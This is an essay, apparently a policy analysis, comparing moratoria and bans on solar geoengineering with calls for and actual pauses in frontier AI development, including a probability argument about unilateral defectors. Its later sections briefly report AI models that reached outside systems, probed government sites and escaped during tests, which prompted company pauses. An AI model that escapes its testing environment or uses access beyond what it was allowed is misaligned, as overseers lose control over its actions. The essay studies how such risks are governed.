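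African environment ministers have called for non-use repeatedly since 2023, and Vanuatu and the European Parliament have made similar calls. Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, does not object in principle to a non-use agreement but criticises how people are pursuing it. Academics, most of them at institutions in rich countries, drafted the 2022 proposal, and civil society groups were largely absent when the African ministers took their position. Hassan worries that campaigners treat the proposal as a finished solution before the countries most at risk have had a chance to shape it.

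In April 2026 the European Union's foreign ministers chose a weaker measure than the Parliament had wanted. Their *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) call for a moratorium on deployment, close monitoring of geoengineering projects and full application of the precautionary principle. The conclusions leave research rules for later discussion, and they don't define deployment or give conditions for ending the moratorium. They are a statement of policy, not a law. Monitoring will be difficult because, according to the Centre for Future Generations, Europe has no way to detect whether another state is testing the technology.

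The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. Its supporters disagree about what it requires for solar geoengineering. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) concludes that international law weighs against using the technology. The legal scholars Davies and Vinders, as summarised by Alemanno and Sugiyama, argue that the principle cannot settle the matter because both using the technology and not using it are risky. Davies and Vinders have the stronger argument, because anyone who concludes that precaution requires non-use must also believe something else, for example that people should not interfere with nature on this scale, or that the risks of geoengineering are worse than those of the warming it would prevent.

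### Bans in American states

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, while SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* counts 37 states as of July 2026. Most of the bills have failed.

Florida's law prohibits releasing substances "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* quotes it. Violating it is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000. Public airports must file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather modification equipment, and the state runs a website where people can report suspicious activity in the sky.

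Hester and Segall report that Florida has not documented any violations of its law. This is more likely because there was nothing to deter than because the law deters people, since the state's environmental agency had not received an application for weather modification in 68 years. The law also cannot keep particles out of the state, because anyone who released enough sulphur over another state to cool the planet would put some of it over Florida.

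Some of the other bills are so broad that they might criminalise running a climate model. Five states that have proposed or passed bans also have cloud seeding programmes. Hester and Segall suggest that states instead require a permit for any outdoor release above a set amount, publish the applications and decisions, and punish anyone who goes ahead without permission. Edward Parson, quoted in SRM360's *Beyond the Ban*, called the proposal "necessary, constructive, and well-reasoned". With a permit system, a state would at least know who was doing what, whereas a ban gives researchers a reason to leave or keep their work quiet.

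### Did blocking research prevent use?

The argument in Heninger's case study has four premises:

1. Cooling the planet would be worth far more than it costs. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.
2. A large country could afford to do it alone and would come out ahead by something like $10 billion a year.
3. Large countries seem unwilling to start without outdoor experiments that measure how well the technology works and how risky it is.
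4. Opponents have prevented those experiments. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against the few experiments that teams propose.

Heninger concludes that opposition to research has helped to prevent use.

The fourth premise has held up fairly well. Since 2023 Harvard has abandoned SCoPEx and Alameda has refused the salt spray. Church reports that in May 2026 Stardust gave up its plan to test outdoors that spring and said it would run outdoor tests only with a government that set the rules. The British SPICE team, however, cancelled its test partly because of a patent.

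The first premise depends on Heninger's judgement that the side effects of geoengineering are much smaller than the damage from continued warming. Heninger allows about $100 billion a year for lost solar power and possibly slower crop growth. That may be right for the world as a whole, but it would do little to reassure a country that might lose its monsoon, and the scientists who could estimate that risk say they don't know how large it is.

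Heninger reaches the third premise by elimination. Nobody has used geoengineering, and the usual explanations are that it would discourage emission cuts and that no international body exists to govern it. Heninger finds both inadequate, because large countries often pursue their own interests when the law is unclear, and so is left with the missing evidence as the explanation. But elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete. A government might also hold back because its neighbours would blame it for every drought and flood for as long as the programme lasted. No government has announced that it would start if the experiments went well.

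A simpler explanation is that no country has needed geoengineering yet. Aerosols would cool the planet within months or years, and warming is not yet very expensive, so a country can wait. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a later review of Heninger's work, accepts much of this but argues that it does not explain the lack of research, which a sensible country would want to finish well before it needed the results. Both points seem right. Opponents have stopped experiments, but nobody can tell whether they have stopped deployment until some government wants to deploy.

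The review's main doubt is that, although the world might gain trillions of dollars, no single country or company could collect more than a small part. If the real temptation was closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, resisting it was much less impressive. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make, and the review's example, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, already looks small.

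Heninger draws four lessons for AI:

- Preventing research can prevent use.
- A scientist of high standing can break a taboo.
- Scientific consensus influences which research gets funding.
- Small groups of campaigners can block individual projects.

The lessons about funding and campaigners do not apply well to AI, because frontier developers need no grants and can usually build a blocked data centre elsewhere. The lesson about preventing research is truer of AI than of geoengineering, since a training run that never happens produces no model to use. But the review doubts that a taboo could prevent such runs. Geoengineering was a small field when scientists avoided it, whereas AI already has a huge literature and many people who have built careers on it. Events since 2023 support this view. One famous scientist was enough to end a taboo in geoengineering, but AI has kept growing without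 a taboo even though Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of its most eminent researchers, have warned publicly about its dangers.

### Other technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of examples of restraint across a much wider range of technologies. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In the early 1990s an American military research agency ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines.

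Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they mostly remember the weapons that countries did build. When they hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. This correction is useful, but it is hard to know why a government gave something up. Maas admits that the reason was often cost, doubt about whether the technology would work, or a quarrel between departments, and that real concern about risk was the reason in only a few cases.

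In one example, Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnamese supply routes in 1972, around the time the press exposed the operation, and the treaty against hostile weather modification did not open for signature until 1977. The treaty can't have ended the cloud seeding, though it may have prevented a revival.

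Maas also identifies features that made it easier for one country to hold back. The technology took a long time to build, its payoff was uncertain, and nobody could profit from the intermediate stages. A single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Aerosol injection has most of these features. A half-built fleet produces no cooling or revenue, and many people dislike the idea. Frontier AI mostly lacks them, as Maas notes, since a company can sell each new model while it builds the next. Restraint in geoengineering is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that AI developers could do the same.

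### When one actor is enough

Many of the cases on Maas's list did not require everyone to hold back. For example, the world is safer if most countries have no nuclear weapons, even though a few do. Geoengineering is different because particles in the stratosphere spread around the globe, so one actor could change the temperature for everyone.

Suppose *n* actors could each afford a programme, and each has a chance *p* of starting one in the next decade. If they decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

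1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each actor goes ahead | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |

If twenty actors each independently have a 95 per cent chance of holding back, at least one will probably go ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when several well-meaning actors each estimate the value of an action, the first to act is likely to be the one that has overestimated it most.

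The formula assumes that actors do not influence one another's decisions or have common reasons for them, and neither assumption is realistic. If twenty governments all relied on the same scientific report and always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 5 per cent, not 64. Shared evidence and institutions can therefore greatly reduce the danger, provided they do not lead every government to the same mistake.

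Suspicion, by contrast, can raise *p*. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London, in which academics, military officers and former officials played the United States, China, technology companies and other groups. The American and Chinese teams refused any rule that might limit their own research or help the other side. After reports of suspicious research flights, the talks collapsed into accusations, and the players left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, though some of their suspicions were unfounded. The exercise cannot predict what real governments would do, but it shows how *p* could rise for everyone at once. If it rose from 5 to 10 per cent for twenty actors, the chance of at least one programme would rise from 64 to 88 per cent.

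Heninger concludes that only large countries or groups of countries could realistically deploy solar geoengineering unilaterally. A coastal city could protect itself more cheaply with levees. One of the largest oil companies, which earn $10–25 billion a year, might be able to pay, but it would risk losing important markets. Alemanno and Sugiyama see recent private ventures as evidence that the risk of unilateral deployment is growing. Make Sunsets shows that a company will go ahead without anyone's consent, but its balloons come nowhere near cooling the planet. Cooling it would take aircraft and years of continuous flights, which would give other governments time to object, impose sanctions or offer a deal.

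Few developers can build frontier AI, but building it is their normal business, so a pause would require every one of them to act against its usual interest. If six developers agreed to stop and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. A single defector would not necessarily make the pause useless, since one company training a model is less dangerous than six racing each other. But the AI Impacts review warns that one sufficiently powerful system might threaten the whole world, in which case a norm that nearly everyone obeyed would still fail. A country attempting solar geoengineering alone would need years of flights, which would give other governments time to respond. They would not have that time if an AI developer broke the pause and published its model's parameters.

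Governments can reduce the chance of a defector in three ways. They can penalise going ahead, which lowers *p*. They can limit who can go ahead, which lowers *n* and is part of the purpose of American restrictions on exporting advanced chips. Or they can replace many separate decisions with a joint one. A moratorium is an attempt at a joint decision, but it does not cover anyone who hasn't joined, such as the United States in the case of the biodiversity decision.

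### Calls for a pause and actual pauses in AI

In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a public six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the Institute asked for by following its own schedule.

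In October 2025 the institute published a statement closer to the biodiversity decision. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support.

People inside the industry have also called for restraint, in an employees' letter of July 2026 and in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among countries, but not a halt of fixed length. Altman agreed, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to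 the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. A coordinated slowdown thus lacked the support of at least one major developer and of the government best placed to enforce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work after their models had reached outside systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press covered in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

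| Call or pause | What it covered | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, at every developer | At least six months | The passing of time, during which developers would agree on safety protocols |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence, anywhere | No limit | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
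| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks and outside tests of cyberattack skills | Several weeks for the training tasks | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | No fixed limit | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards |

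The two public appeals covered the whole industry but had little measurable effect. The three company pauses did take place, but each covered one developer, and two lasted only weeks. They are good evidence that a company can quickly stop part of its work after a scare. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment, or for long enough to lose its competitive position. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause.

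The company pauses were not moratoria in the sense of the biodiversity decision, because no one else had agreed to them and each company alone could judge whether the conditions of its pause had been met. This made the pauses easy to start and would also have made them easy to end early.

### Learning enough to lift a moratorium

Under the biodiversity decision, geoengineering should wait for an adequate scientific basis, and OpenAI said that its training would wait for better safeguards. Both conditions require new knowledge. If a halt also prevents people from acquiring that knowledge, the conditions for ending it can never be met, and a temporary measure becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

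According to the AI Impacts review, opponents object to geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but that evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked the experiments. The Centre for Future Generations therefore insists that a moratorium on deployment must not become one on research. The Federation of American Scientists adds that an early ban could deprive people of a useful tool in a climate emergency. Worse, a desperate government might use the tool anyway, knowing less about it than it could have.

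Church rejects the whole argument, holding, like Robock, that only large-scale use could reveal the effects, and adding that small experiments can make the technology seem normal. On this view, a moratorium that allows outdoor experiments is a "Trojan horse". But even a small release can show how particles clump together or react with ozone, and a bad result could be a reason to abandon a material. If Church were right that only large-scale use could reveal the effects, the honest course would be to support permanent non-use, as Church does, because the evidence needed to end a moratorium could never arrive.

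The objection has less force for AI at first. If every developer stopped training larger models tomorrow, researchers could still study existing models, and much about those remains unexplained. Geoengineering researchers have no existing programme to study. The objection would get stronger over time, because some faults may appear only in more capable models, and a safeguard that works on today's models may fail on their successors.

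The objection is strongest when a pause covers testing as well as training. In August Anthropic halted outside evaluations of cyberattack skills, and in September OpenAI's pause included evaluation. Both companies had reason to do this, since some of the models had escaped during tests. But companies also use these tests to find out how dangerous their models are and whether a new safeguard works.

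An AI moratorium would need an exemption like the one for small-scale studies in the 2010 biodiversity decision. It could allow researchers to test existing models if the work answered a specific safety question, an outside expert had checked that the test was isolated, and someone had assessed beforehand what would happen if the isolation failed. Its drafters would also have to define a controlled setting and designate a body to decide whether a study qualifies, neither of which the 2010 decision does.
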